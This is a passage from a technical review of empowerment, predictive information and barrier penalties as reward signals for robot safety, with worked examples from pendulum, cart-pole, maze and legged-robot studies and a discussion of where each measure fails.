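At a total power of 1, all the power goes into the stronger direction, which consists mostly of changes in speed, and the upright pendulum has higher empowerment. The weaker direction gets no power until the total exceeds about 45 for the hanging pendulum and 55 for the upright one. Above these thresholds, the smaller singular value also affects empowerment, and it is larger for the hanging pendulum. The order reverses at a total power of about 251, so a greedy agent choosing between these two states would prefer the upright one at lower power and the hanging one at higher power. The paper prints $\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i^2$ in the capacity formula,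 which would give values of 0.74 and 0.71 bits at power 1 and reverse the order at about 33.

More accurate sensors have the same effect as more power, because only the ratio of power to noise matters. At a total power of 1, the order also reverses if the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to below about 0.06. If the sensor reads only the angle, both positions have the same value, 0.035 bits, because the top row of the matrix is the same for both.

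The reversal also depends on the time step. The three-step formula updates the angle with the old speed and the speed with the old angle. On a chart of angle against speed, each step shrinks areas by 10% near upright and enlarges them by 10% near hanging, whereas the motion of a frictionless pendulum preserves them. Solving the motion near each position exactly between the same three kicks gives an empowerment of 1.10 bits for upright and 0.92 for hanging at a power of 1, and upright then has the higher empowerment at every power. Zhao and colleagues use the three-step formula as the true map when they judge estimates of empowerment, so they are comparing those estimates with an approximation. Anyone who reports that an agent prefers a state because of its empowerment needs to state the power, noise, sensor, time step and horizon.

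### Empowerment and sensitivity

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) explain more generally why the upright position tends to score high. They consider small actions and small noise around the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing. They calculate how a final state responds to an early action by multiplying the responses of all the steps in between. The resulting matrix serves as $G$, so empowerment depends on how sensitive the final state is to the agent's actions.

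Empowerment is connected to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow in a dynamical system. For a 1 m pendulum near upright, a disturbance grows by a factor of about 23 per second. Once this growth dominates, and as long as the linear approximation holds, each extra second of horizon adds $\log_2 23$, or about 4.5 bits, to the upright pendulum's empowerment. Near the bottom, disturbances swing back and forth without growing, so a longer horizon adds much less. Tiomkin and colleagues define "control Lyapunov exponents", which measure growth only for disturbances that the agent's actions can cause.

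Greedy control also balanced three simulated systems without any task reward, using their known equations of motion. The first was a 1 kg pendulum with a motor limited to 1 newton metre, about a tenth of the torque needed to hold it horizontal. With a horizon of half a second, the agent swung the pendulum back and forth at full torque, got it to the top after about 13 seconds, and then kept it there with very small torques. The other two systems were a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint and a pole on a 10 kg cart.

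These results are impressive for such a short horizon, but in these systems the most sensitive state happens to be the one the researchers wanted. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method leads an agent only to very specific states and that greedy control is unlikely to work for something as complex as a humanoid robot. They expect empowerment to help most early in learning, combined with rewards for particular goals. This prediction is about learning speed, which their experiments did not test, and not about safety.

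### Systems without noise

The Gaussian channel has a finite capacity only because it contains noise. If an agent could set and read a position exactly, it could encode a message of any length in the decimal places. Each tenfold reduction in the noise adds about 3.3 bits for every direction that receives power. Without noise, every state in which the agent can influence anything has infinite empowerment, so a robot in an open field scores the same as one in a narrow passage. One solution is to assume some sensor noise, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does to keep the capacity finite.

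Daubt and Redder (2026) change the definition instead in *C-STEP*, a method for making robots navigate more safely. They first add a small amount of noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$, the same in every state. The capacity then consists of the largest possible entropy of the next state minus $\ln(\epsilon\sqrt{2\pi e})$. The second part grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but it is equal for all states and cannot affect their ranking, so they drop it. What remains is largest when the agent spreads its final states evenly over the region it can reach, and it then equals the logarithm of that region's volume. They count only states that the agent can reach without a collision on the way:

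$$\mathcal{E}_T(x) = \log \lambda\left(\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x)\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ stands for volume, $T$ is the horizon in seconds, and $\mathcal{R}_{T,\text{free}}(x)$ is the set of states that collision-free motions from $x$ can reach after time $T$.

Suppose a small robot can move up to 1 m in any direction within the horizon. In an open space it can reach an area of 3.14 square metres, and the base-2 logarithm of that area gives a value of 1.65 bits. Against a straight wall the area is half as large, so the value is 1 bit lower. In the middle of a corridor half a metre wide, the area is about 1 square metre and the value is close to 0, although the robot is not trapped. Measuring area in square centimetres would raise all three values by about 13.3 bits. The choice of unit does not change which state ranks highest, but it matters when a designer combines the value with a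 task reward, especially by multiplication, as Daubt and Redder do.

Daubt and Redder estimate the volume by sampling. From the current state, a simulator runs a number of possible control sequences for the length of the horizon and checks each resulting path for collisions. The algorithm estimates the total region by drawing a convex hull (the tightest outline without dents) around all the final positions. It then groups the endpoints of colliding paths into clusters, draws a hull around each cluster, and subtracts the volume of these hulls from the total. In a drone simulation, they used 150 paths of one second each.

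The estimate simplifies the definition in two ways. It records only final positions, so a path that ends just short of a wall at full speed counts the same as one that ends there at rest. The subtraction can also remove a place that the robot can reach safely by going around an obstacle, if another path to that place would collide.

C-STEP also requires the simulator to recognise collisions, which the 2005 definition does not. The simulator doesn't need a list of safe states or a map of the whole environment. In the original definition, a wall lowers empowerment because it stops the agent, whereas C-STEP disqualifies any path that touches the wall, even if the robot could have bounced off and continued.

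### Estimating empowerment from experience

A robot that learns by trial and error usually has no equations from which to derive $G$. One approach is to train a neural network to guess which action led to an observed outcome. If it guesses well, the actions must have had distinguishable effects. Let $\omega(A \mid s)$ be the distribution from which the agent draws its trial actions, $p(A \mid O, s)$ the true probability of an action given the outcome, and $q(A \mid O, s)$ the network's guess. For any choice of $\omega$,

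$$I(A;O \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(A \mid O,s)}{\omega(A \mid s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(A \mid O,s)}{\omega(A \mid s)}\right]$$

The term $D_{KL}$ measures how far the guess is from the truth. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives a value that is too low or exactly right, called a variational lower bound. Zhao and colleagues print the inequality sign the wrong way round. Training improves $q$ to tighten the bound and adjusts $\omega$ to find the most informative actions.

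The gripper in free space has four commands and 2 bits of empowerment. If the network always gives the correct command a probability of only 0.7, the bound is $\log_2(0.7/0.25)$, or about 1.5 bits. This underestimate would be harmless if it were the same in every state, but a network is usually less accurate in states that are rare in its training data. The bound then underestimates empowerment more in those states, and an agent that avoids them never collects the data that would correct the error.

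Zhao and colleagues developed Latent Gaussian Channel Empowerment, or Latent-GCE, to avoid the bound. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019) had already used a learned channel of this kind in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, where an agent swung up a pendulum using only images. Latent-GCE repeats the following steps:

1. The current policy runs in the environment, and the program stores each starting state, the next $H$ actions, and the state that follows them.
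2. One network compresses states or images into short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and another does the same with sequences of actions. Both train with decoders that have to reconstruct the original input, so that the compressed versions keep the important information.
3. A third network takes a compressed state and outputs a matrix $G$. Multiplying $G$ by the compressed action sequence should predict the compressed final state, and training reduces the prediction error.
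4. The program finds the singular values of $G$, divides the power by water-filling, and calculates the capacity.
5. The capacity becomes the reward for each state, and a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

The method trains two sets of parameters, one for the channel and one for the policy, while the variational methods generally need three. Zhao and colleagues describe the estimate as unbiased. More precisely, the last calculation is exact for the channel that the networks have learned. The capacity can still be wrong if the system does not fit a linear channel even after compression, or if the training data miss an important part of the environment. Zhao and colleagues also assume noise of variance 1 in the compressed space, so stretching that space would raise every value in bits.

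### Tests without a task reward

Zhao and colleagues tested Latent-GCE on five simulated systems, with empowerment as the only reward.

| System | Behaviour after training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a box | Moved to the centre | Two variational methods also succeeded |
| Pendulum | Balanced upright consistently | Neither variational method did so consistently |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Brought the pole upright | Final performance similar to training with rewards for the angle |
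| Pendulum seen in images | Swung up and balanced | One variational method failed to rate upright highly |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Stayed standing | A random policy fell over |

Five methods were also used to map estimated empowerment for the ball and the pendulum: Latent-GCE, the two variational methods (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015; Karl and colleagues, 2019) and two methods for discovering skills. All five produced the right map for the ball, with the highest values in the middle of the box. For the pendulum, only Latent-GCE and the 2019 method came close to the map from the three-step formula. The skill-discovery methods were built for a different purpose, so their failure on the pendulum is weak evidence of how well they discover skills.

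The 2019 method produced a roughly correct empowerment map, with a high value for the upright position, but agents trained with it did not reliably balance the pendulum. Zhao and colleagues describe their map as smoother and better at distinguishing states, which may explain the difference. Across ten seeds, their estimates varied less and settled sooner than those of the other methods. Their map settled within about 200,000 training steps, and the policy after about 1 million.

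The cart-pole test was the only one that compared empowerment with task rewards, of which there were two. One gave the agent $-\theta^2$ at every step, and the other gave it a point whenever the pole was within 18 degrees of upright. Empowerment led to similar final performance, and the agent learned about as fast as with the first reward. This is good evidence that empowerment can replace a hand-written reward when the desired state also has the highest empowerment.

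The agent received images as two consecutive frames of 64 by 64 pixels, because a single frame does not show speed. The hopper test used a horizon of 64 steps and measured the average height of the robot's torso over 200 steps. Beating a random policy is easy on this measure, since almost any method that learns to stand will do so.

None of the five tests counted violations. They tested control, showing that an agent can find and hold a state with high empowerment, and the cart-pole comparison also tested learning speed. Only the two-tunnel maze in the same paper tested whether empowerment changes the choice between a narrow route and a wide one.

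### Horizons that are too short or too long

If the horizon is too short, a state can score well even when a crash is already unavoidable. For example, suppose a robot on a straight track is 0.9 m from a wall and moving towards it at 2 m per second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m per second every second, so it needs at least 1 m to stop and will hit the wall. But it travels only 0.75 m in the first half second of full braking, so C-STEP still finds collision-free paths with a half-second horizon, though it finds none with a one-second horizon.

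Daubt and Redder therefore suggest setting the horizon to the time the system needs to stop from its highest speed, and adjusting it from there. They warn that with a much longer horizon, all the sampled paths may end in collisions. A robot that could avoid a collision by braking would then appear to have no safe future, because none of the random control sequences made it brake in time.

Exact calculation has a different problem with long horizons. In the 10 by 10 maze, once the horizon is long enough to reach every cell from any other, all cells have the same empowerment, $\log_2 100$ or 6.64 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. The amount of computation also limits the horizon. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses five steps in a grid with four rooms, so that the agent can take other rooms into account while the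 calculation stays manageable. With up to nine actions per cell, there are up to 59,049 five-step sequences.

In noisy environments, a longer horizon can make the estimate worse because the 2005 definition fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) demonstrates this in a grid where the allowed moves alternate from cell to cell in a chessboard pattern, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap. Sometimes the agent fails to move, so the rest of a fixed sequence no longer matches the cells and leads to the trap. Longer sequences therefore give lower empowerment, even though an agent that checks its position before each move can cross the grid safely.

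In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) replace fixed action sequences with policies that can respond to what the agent observes. When nothing is random, the two versions give the same result. The paper compares them under noise on a "Windy Bridge", a three-step crossing between areas of water, with a narrow strip of land on one side and a large open space on the other. Wind sometimes moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and in the water its empowerment is zero. With fixed sequences, empowerment drops in the middle of the bridge, so an agent that always moves towards higher values never crosses. Process empowerment, the policy-based version, rises steadily towards the open space.

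They also used both versions to correct a simple plan that always moved right along a hallway with a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, both versions guided the agent around the obstacle. When a random movement replaced the chosen one 20% of the time, only process empowerment did.

The drop in empowerment on the bridge can be useful for safety, because wind can blow even an attentive agent into the water, and a designer might prefer the agent to stay on land. Process empowerment better reflects what the agent could do on the other side, but it doesn't measure the probability of getting there alive. It also includes some influence of the noise itself, because it counts the observations along the way as part of the information about the outcome. So far the method works only in discrete environments, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. *Goal Revelation as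 a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies a similar version to people, gives an upper limit of $T \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|$ bits for $T$ steps with $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions.

### Dangers that leave the agent's options open

Some boundaries, such as a line on the floor around a machine under repair, do not restrict movement. If a robot can cross the line and come back, it has the same options on both sides, so its empowerment stays the same. Raising the power, improving the sensors or extending the horizon does not make the line affect empowerment.

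C-STEP can take the line into account if its simulator treats crossing the line as a collision. Paths that cross it then no longer count, and the value falls as the robot approaches. But a designer has to specify the boundary, as with a barrier penalty.

In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) found that a pendulum's empowerment was highest when it stood upright and at rest, and they described states with high empowerment as having "high stability". The upright pendulum is stable only while the controller keeps working. If an emergency stop cuts the power, the pendulum falls from the state with the highest empowerment. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues ask whether maximising empowerment could itself make a system unstable. They do not expect this when power is limited, but they leave the formal analysis to future work.

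Adding a chance of control failure to the calculation does not necessarily fix this. If the controller fails 10% of the time in every state, and the sensor shows when it has failed, every state's empowerment drops by 10% and the upright position still ranks higher. The ranking can change only if falling also removes some of the agent's later options, for example by breaking the machine, and the horizon is long enough to include that loss.

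## Predictive information as a reward for varied but predictable behaviour

Predictive information depends on the sensor readings a robot has actually received. The main experiments, from 2006 to 2016, tested whether it could get robots to move in coordinated ways, with or without a task. Rifel's 2025 proposal is to use predictive information as a reward for safety instead.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a stream of data:

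$$I_{\text{pred}} = I(O_{\text{past}}; O_{\text{future}}) = H(O_{\text{future}}) - H(O_{\text{future}} \mid O_{\text{past}})$$

Predictive information was proposed as a measure of complexity that does not count randomness. A long series of coin flips takes many bits to write down, but its predictive information is zero because past flips do not help predict later ones.

Estimating this quantity over the whole past and future would take far more data than a robot can collect. Robotics researchers therefore use the one-step form, which is the difference between two entropies:

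$$I(O_t; O_{t+1}) = H(O_{t+1}) - H(O_{t+1} \mid O_t)$$

The first term rewards variety, and the second subtracts whatever remains unpredictable.

| Stream of readings | Entropy of the next reading | Entropy once the current reading is known | One-step predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Fair coin flips | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Steady cycle: 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
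| The same cycle, with a 10% chance of repeating a value | 2 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.53 bits |
| Pairs: 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The one-step form can miss predictable structure, as the stream of pairs shows. Two remembered readings are enough to predict the stream perfectly, but a single 0 is equally likely to be followed by a 0 or a 1. The full predictive information is 2 bits, enough to identify the current position in the four-step pattern. Bialek and colleagues show that the two forms agree when the next reading depends only on the current one. *Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2009) acknowledges that robots generally do not meet this condition and uses the one-step form as an approximation. For example, a swinging pendulum that senses only its angle does not meet the condition, because it passes through the same angle in both directions.

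### A still pole and a turning pole

Suppose a sensor reads a pole's angle every 0.02 seconds and sorts it into 12 bins of 30 degrees. A pole held still stays in one bin and scores 0 bits of predictive information. A pole that makes a full turn every 1.2 seconds spends five steps in each bin, so its readings have an entropy of 3.58 bits. Knowing the current bin reduces the uncertainty about the next reading to 0.72 bits, so the spinning pole scores about 2.9 bits. An agent rewarded only for predictive information would prefer spinning the pole to balancing it.

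This result depends on bin width. With finer bins, a regular wobble around the upright position also earns a reward. Without bins, the size of the movement has no effect of its own, because multiplying every reading by the same number leaves mutual information unchanged. A wobble of a tenth of a degree then scores as much as a swing of 10 degrees if the noise is also a hundred times smaller.

### Estimating it from sensor data

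The simplest way to estimate predictive information is to divide each sensor's range into bins, count how often each pair of bins occurs in succession, and put the frequencies into the formula. The maximum score for one sensor rises with the number of bins, from 2 bits with four bins to 4.9 bits with thirty. In the 2013 work on the cart-pole, Zahedi and colleagues therefore divide the value by its theoretical maximum before adding it to the task reward.

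The table of counts grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Twelve joint sensors with four bins each have about 16.8 million possible combined readings, and a table of pairs of successive readings has that number squared, about 280 trillion cells. For a robot with twelve joints, Zahedi and colleagues instead chose 20 of the 66 possible pairs of sensors at random, calculated the predictive information of each pair, and added the results. Using more pairs did not change the estimate.

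Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2016), in *Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents*, simplify further by computing predictive information for each sensor separately and averaging the results. This takes much less data but ignores how the sensors vary together. Two legs that strike each other on every stride score as well as two that alternate cleanly, as long as each leg's readings are equally varied and predictable in both cases.

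With too little data, a random stream can appear predictable. A random stream with 16 equally likely readings has no predictive information, but an estimate from 100 successive pairs would be about 1.5 bits, because most of the 256 possible pairs never occur. With only two possible readings per sensor, the error from 100 pairs is below 0.01 bits. Montúfar and colleagues used 100 readings at a time with one bit per sensor, so their estimates should largely avoid this problem.

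### A local version that makes motion less stable

Counting also assumes that the robot behaves in the same way for long enough to collect statistics. Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, wanted robots that keep changing what they do, so they developed a time-local version. It starts from the robot's actual reading a few steps ago and considers only the variation that could have arisen since then. With a window of two steps, it works as follows:

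1. A model learns to predict each sensor reading from the one before.
2. The program takes the reading from two steps ago and applies the model twice to predict the current reading. The difference between this prediction and the actual reading shows how far small disturbances have spread.
3. The program changes the controller in the direction that would make such disturbances grow more. This change follows the gradient, or slope, of the time-local predictive information.

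For a single sensor, let $L$ be the factor by which a small disturbance grows in one step. The time-local value is then

$$I^{\tau=2} = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + L^2\right)$$

The value is 0.16 bits if each disturbance halves at every step ($L = 0.5$) and 1.16 bits if it doubles ($L = 2$). The ordinary one-step form also increases with $L$. For a linear system with steady Gaussian noise and $L$ between 0 and 1, it equals $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-L^2)$, which is 0.21 bits at $L = 0.5$ and 2.8 bits at $L = 0.99$. A controller that quickly corrects a push therefore earns less than one that lets the effects linger. This counts against predictive information as a safety reward, because a robot near people should usually recover from a push as quickly as possible.

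Martius and colleagues acknowledge that increasing the value generally destabilises the system. The motors' limited range keeps the motion from growing forever, and a second part of their rule steers the motors to where they respond most strongly to changes in the sensors. They also summarise an earlier study of linear systems, *Information-driven self-organization* (2011), in which a controller learned to resonate with an oscillation already present in its surroundings. Resonance produces large movements efficiently, but it can also damage a machine.

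The update rule also leaves out the term for prediction error. Martius and colleagues assume that this error does not depend on the controller's settings, because simple controllers typically produce predictable movement. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, but the omission matters for safety because the missing term would penalise erratic behaviour.

A robot that follows this rule may never settle on a final policy. In a test with one simulated neuron that received its own output as input, the rule weakened the neuron's current stable state until the neuron jumped to another, then weakened that state too. A safety test of such a robot would have to cover its whole period of operation, because safe behaviour in one hour is weak evidence of safe behaviour in the next.

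### Robots with no task

*Predictive information and explorative behavior of autonomous robots* (Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2008) measured predictive information for a two-wheeled robot in a rectangular arena with obstacles. Each wheel had a simple controller that fed the wheel's measured speed back into its next command. Martius and colleagues report that predictive information peaked at a feedback strength that kept the wheels turning in one direction but still let outside disturbances affect them.

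Zahedi, Ay and Der then used predictive information to train simulated robots. The robots had two wheels, were 10 cm across, and moved around an empty arena of 8 by 8 m, either alone or hinged together in chains of three or five. In some runs each robot had one controller for both wheels, and in others each wheel had its own. The controllers could not communicate and sensed only the actual speed of their own wheels. They updated ten times per second for a million steps, or about 28 hours of simulated time.

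Predictive information increased in all six set-ups. A single robot with a separate controller for each wheel came closest to its maximum, reaching 1.80 of a possible 2 bits. When it drove straight, its wheels alternated between a faster and a slower speed from one step to the next. About 5% of the time, the controller at the slower speed chose an unusual command, and the robot began to spin or reverse. As a result, the sensor readings varied widely but remained largely predictable. On a physical robot, changing speed ten times per second could wear out the motors.

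A chain moved only if most of its robots pushed the same way. Zahedi, Ay and Der therefore measured coordination indirectly, by how evenly and quickly the middle robot visited 400 patches of the arena. The chain of five robots with ten separate wheel controllers took the least time to explore well, although its predictive information was only 0.84 bits per wheel. If one controller tried to reverse its wheel, the other wheels dragged it onward, so the controller's sensor reading stayed the same and it often returned to the common direction.

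The single robot thus had more than twice the predictive information per wheel but took much longer to explore well. Zahedi, Ay and Der warn that one cannot tell from an increase in predictive information alone how a robot's behaviour has changed. Controllers that ran both wheels also scored lower than they could have. When the researchers gave one of them the solution found by two separate controllers, it kept that solution and its high score. The learning rule had previously stopped at a worse solution, so a disappointing result may be due to the learning method rather than the reward.

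Martius and colleagues applied the time-local version to two more complicated simulated machines. One, the Armband, is a closed loop of segments with 12 hinges and 6 sliding joints, each with its own controller. With fixed settings it barely moved. Once the controllers could adjust themselves quickly enough, it began to roll, climbed over obstacles and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when the researchers switched off the adjustment. The coordination is impressive because each controller senses only one joint. But the robot found the walls by hitting them, and each collision would have been a violation if wall contact had been defined as unsafe.

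The other robot was a humanoid with 17 joints and one controller for its whole body. It spent 40 minutes in each of four environments: on flat ground, hanging from an elastic rope, attached to a high bar, and in a narrow pit. The controller's parameters developed differently in each environment, and the robot made a succession of coordinated movements. The runs began with the robot upright or slightly tilted, but Martius and colleagues describe the robot on flat ground as lying down. The reward did not discourage falling, and a robot on the floor can still move its joints in varied and predictable ways.

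*Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) and its successor, *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), later used predictive information for a different purpose. They used it to generate a robot's behaviour and measured how people perceived the robot. Their findings concern people's impressions of the robot, which may differ from how safe it is.

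### Adding a task

Predictive information can also serve as the fitness score in an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variants of a controller, keeps those with the highest scores and varies them again. In *Evolving Spatiotemporal Coordination in a Modular Robotic System*, Prokopenko, Gerasimov and Tanev (2006) used this method on a simulated snake-like robot without legs or wheels. The robot also had no sensors, so they calculated a generalised form of predictive information from the states of its actuators, the parts that move the body. The evolved robot moved in a regular pattern and coped well with difficult terrain.

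Montúfar and colleagues report that a snake robot moved more robustly when its fitness included predictive information than when it depended only on distance travelled. This is the best evidence that predictive information can help a robot cope with unfamiliar conditions. But robustness here means that the snake kept moving over rough ground, so a snake that did so by striking everything in its path could do equally well.

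Montúfar and colleagues tested predictive information on a simulated six-legged robot called Svenja, modelled on an ant. It had 24 controllable movements, 24 joint sensors and 6 foot sensors, and its task was to walk forward quickly. Zahedi and colleagues had added the two rewards together in 2013, with weaker final results than the task reward alone in some tests. Montúfar and colleagues multiplied them instead:

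$$r = r_{\text{task}}^{\,\xi}\; r_{\text{PI}}^{\,1-\xi}$$

Here $\xi$, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of the task, and both rewards have roughly the same maximum. They also squared the result and made it negative when the robot walked backwards. With multiplication, it is harder for a high value of one reward to make up for a very low value of the other. Suppose one gait has a task reward of 1 and a predictive information reward of 0.01, while another has 0.6 and 0.5. With $\xi = 0.75$, the product is 0.32 for the first gait and 0.57 for the second. A weighted sum with the same proportions would be higher for the first gait, at 0.75 compared with 0.58.

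Montúfar and colleagues tested five values of $\xi$, with 30 training runs for each. The robots walked fastest on average with $\xi = 0.75$. With the task reward alone, some runs found good gaits, but more than half made no significant progress and a few suddenly lost much of their speed. They suggest that predictive information smooths out poor solutions in which learning would otherwise get stuck. Faster walking usually went with higher predictive information (correlation 0.79).

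Multiplying the rewards may not explain the improvement, because Montúfar and colleagues found similar benefits with a weighted sum. Their robot and learning algorithm also differed from those of 2013. They cite a 2016 study by Schossau, Adami and Hintze that also multiplied the rewards but found no substantial benefit. That study used evolution and a simpler two-dimensional world. Predictive information therefore seems to help with some combinations of robot, task and learning method, but the evidence is not enough to predict which ones.

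The Svenja experiment included two features related to safety. After every 1,000 control steps, the researchers added noise to the next ten commands to imitate a gust of wind, and the robot received a small penalty if its head or rear touched the floor. The main results report speed and predictive information but no count of these contacts. These results are evidence about learning to walk, and the claim that predictive information makes the policies more robust is an interpretation of the learning curves.

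### Is predictable behaviour safe?

Predictability has advantages for safety. A safety filter that simulates the next few steps works better when the robot behaves as its model expects, and people can more easily keep out of the way of a robot with regular movements. Loss of control can also make sensor readings erratic, for example when wheels slip on a wet floor. A reward that subtracts the unpredictable part of the readings would then discourage the robot from driving where it slips.

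But a crash can be entirely predictable. Suppose a robot drives back and forth along a corridor and hits the wall at each end. Its sensors cycle through four readings: moving right, hitting the right wall, moving left, and hitting the left wall. If another robot turns around before it reaches the walls, and its readings also form a cycle of four, both robots have exactly 2 bits of predictive information and so receive the same reward.

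More data or a better estimate would not distinguish the two robots, because relabelling the readings does not change mutual information. The method needs no predefined meaning for any sensor, which *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* presents as an advantage. For safety this is a serious weakness, because the method treats a signal from a collision sensor like any other.

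A crash can even raise the score. Suppose a robot cycles through four readings for 800 steps, then falls over and sends a fifth, constant reading for the remaining 200. Each reading fills a fifth of the episode, so their entropy is 2.32 bits, and almost every reading still determines the next. Calculating the reward over the whole episode, as Zahedi and colleagues do for the cart-pole, gives this robot about 2.3 bits and a robot that never fell 2 bits. If, and only if, the episode continues after the fall, a short sliding window would reduce the problem, because the constant readings would soon bring the reward down to zero.

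### How it differs from empowerment

Unlike empowerment, predictive information depends on the policy the agent follows. A motionless robot in an open grid cell has its full 2.32 bits of empowerment, but it has no predictive information because its readings never change. If its motors fail and a turntable carries it through four positions, it has 2 bits of predictive information and no empowerment.

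Predictive information cannot on its own mark a particular place as dangerous. It scores a stretch of behaviour, and the same state can belong to a high-scoring stretch or a low-scoring one, whereas empowerment gives each state a value. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) presents both measures as ways to produce self-organising behaviour, and notes that researchers have so far applied predictive information to agents without memory, which choose each action from the current sensor reading alone.

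The two rewards can also conflict. In the pendulum experiments by Zhao and colleagues, maximising empowerment led the agent to balance upright, where coarse angle readings would have no predictive information. In Rifel's planned pendulum test, empowerment would therefore tend to favour balancing, while predictive information would tend to favour swinging or spinning. The result of combining them may therefore depend largely on their relative weights.

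## Penalties that grow near a boundary

A barrier penalty adds a term for harm, which empowerment and predictive information lack. It is based on a limit that a designer chooses, such as the 12-degree pole angle at which the cart-pole task counts as failed. Some penalties depend only on position, while others also depend on speed. A designer can write the penalty by hand or train it from past failures.

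### A fixed cost beyond the limit

The simplest penalty either subtracts a fixed amount for every step the agent spends beyond the limit or withholds the reward it would otherwise receive. In the cart-pole test by Fivel and colleagues, the agent lost its reward whenever the cart was more than 0.1 m from the centre. The agent's average reward eventually approached the maximum.

A cart 9.9 cm from the centre earned as much as one in the centre, so the reward did not reflect the danger of being near the limit. The agent has to learn that danger through its value function, its running estimate of the points it can still expect from each state. After the agent has crossed the limit a number of times, the estimate falls for the states that usually lead there.

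A fixed penalty is also the same at any distance past the limit. The agent receives the same penalty for a pole at 13 degrees as for one at 40 degrees, so it gains nothing immediately by moving the pole part of the way back.

### Logarithmic and relaxed barriers

A logarithmic barrier rises before the agent reaches the limit. For a pole at angle $\theta$ with a limit of $\theta_{\max} = 12$ degrees, the penalty is

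$$b(\theta) = -\ln\left(1 - \left(\frac{\theta}{\theta_{\max}}\right)^2\right)$$

The penalty is 0 for an upright pole, 0.29 at 6 degrees, 1.83 at 11 degrees and infinite at 12 degrees. Moving from 5 to 6 degrees adds about 0.10 to the penalty, while moving from 10 to 11 adds 0.65.

Because a simulation moves in steps, the pole can jump over the limit, even though in theory the infinite penalty makes it impassable. A pole at 11.5 degrees that is falling at 60 degrees per second will be at 12.7 degrees one step of 0.02 seconds later. At that angle, the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which has no real value, so the program cannot compute a reward.

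Kim, Lee and Park (2024), in *A Learning Framework for Diverse Legged Robot Locomotion Using Barrier-Based Style Rewards*, solve this with a relaxed logarithmic barrier, which they take from trajectory optimisation. Let $z$ be the margin to the limit, positive inside and negative outside. The reward is

$$B(z;\delta) = \begin{cases} \ln z & \text{if } z > \delta \\[4pt] \ln\delta - \dfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(\dfrac{z-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2 - 1\right] & \text{if } z \le \delta \end{cases}$$

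and the penalty is $-B$. The logarithm applies until the margin shrinks to $\delta$, and a quadratic curve continues from there. The two pieces have the same value, slope and curvature where they meet, so the penalty does not jump.

For the pole, let $z = 1 - (\theta/12)^2$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The penalty then becomes quadratic at about 11.4 degrees. At 11 degrees, $z$ is 0.16 and the penalty is 1.83. At 13 degrees, $z$ is −0.174 and the penalty is $2.303 + \frac{1}{2}(3.736^2 - 1)$, or 8.78.

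| Pole angle | Fixed cost of 1 | Logarithmic barrier | Relaxed barrier, $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6° | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 11° | 0 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 12° | 0 | Infinite | 3.80 |
| 13° | 1 | Undefined | 8.78 |

Outside the limit, the relaxed barrier keeps rising, so moving back towards the limit always reduces the penalty. A smaller $\delta$ makes the curve steeper. With $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty at 13 degrees is about 192. The penalty is still finite for any positive $\delta$, so a large enough task reward can outweigh it. In trajectory optimisation, engineers reduce $\delta$ and the barrier's weight in stages to approach the original hard limit. Kim and colleagues keep both constant because they want to guide a legged robot's style of movement without strictly enforcing the limits.

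They set $\delta$ to between 10% and 30% of the permitted range for most quantities. In simulation, doubling or halving it made no noticeable difference to how well the robot followed its commanded speed, though much larger or smaller values could distort its gait. This is useful evidence that the method needs little tuning to preserve task performance, but it does not show how often the robot exceeded its limits. Many of those limits also described a preferred gait or body height, and exceeding them may do no harm.

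Some limits protect the machine. *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, a 2025 paper on a one-legged robot that performs flips, applies relaxed barriers to joint range and transmission load. It gives each barrier a weight and adds them to a separate reward for the movement.

### Taking speed into account

All three penalties in the table depend only on the pole's angle. Under the logarithmic barrier, a motionless pole at 6 degrees and one falling through 6 degrees at 100 degrees per second both receive a penalty of 0.29, but only the motionless one can stay within the limit. With the cart-pole's usual masses, a full push of 10 newtons decelerates the falling pole by about 740 degrees per second squared at 6 degrees and 630 at 12. This can stop the pole before 12 degrees if it passes 6 degrees at no more than about 90 degrees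 per second. A faster pole will cross the limit whatever the agent does, although the motor might still bring it upright afterwards.

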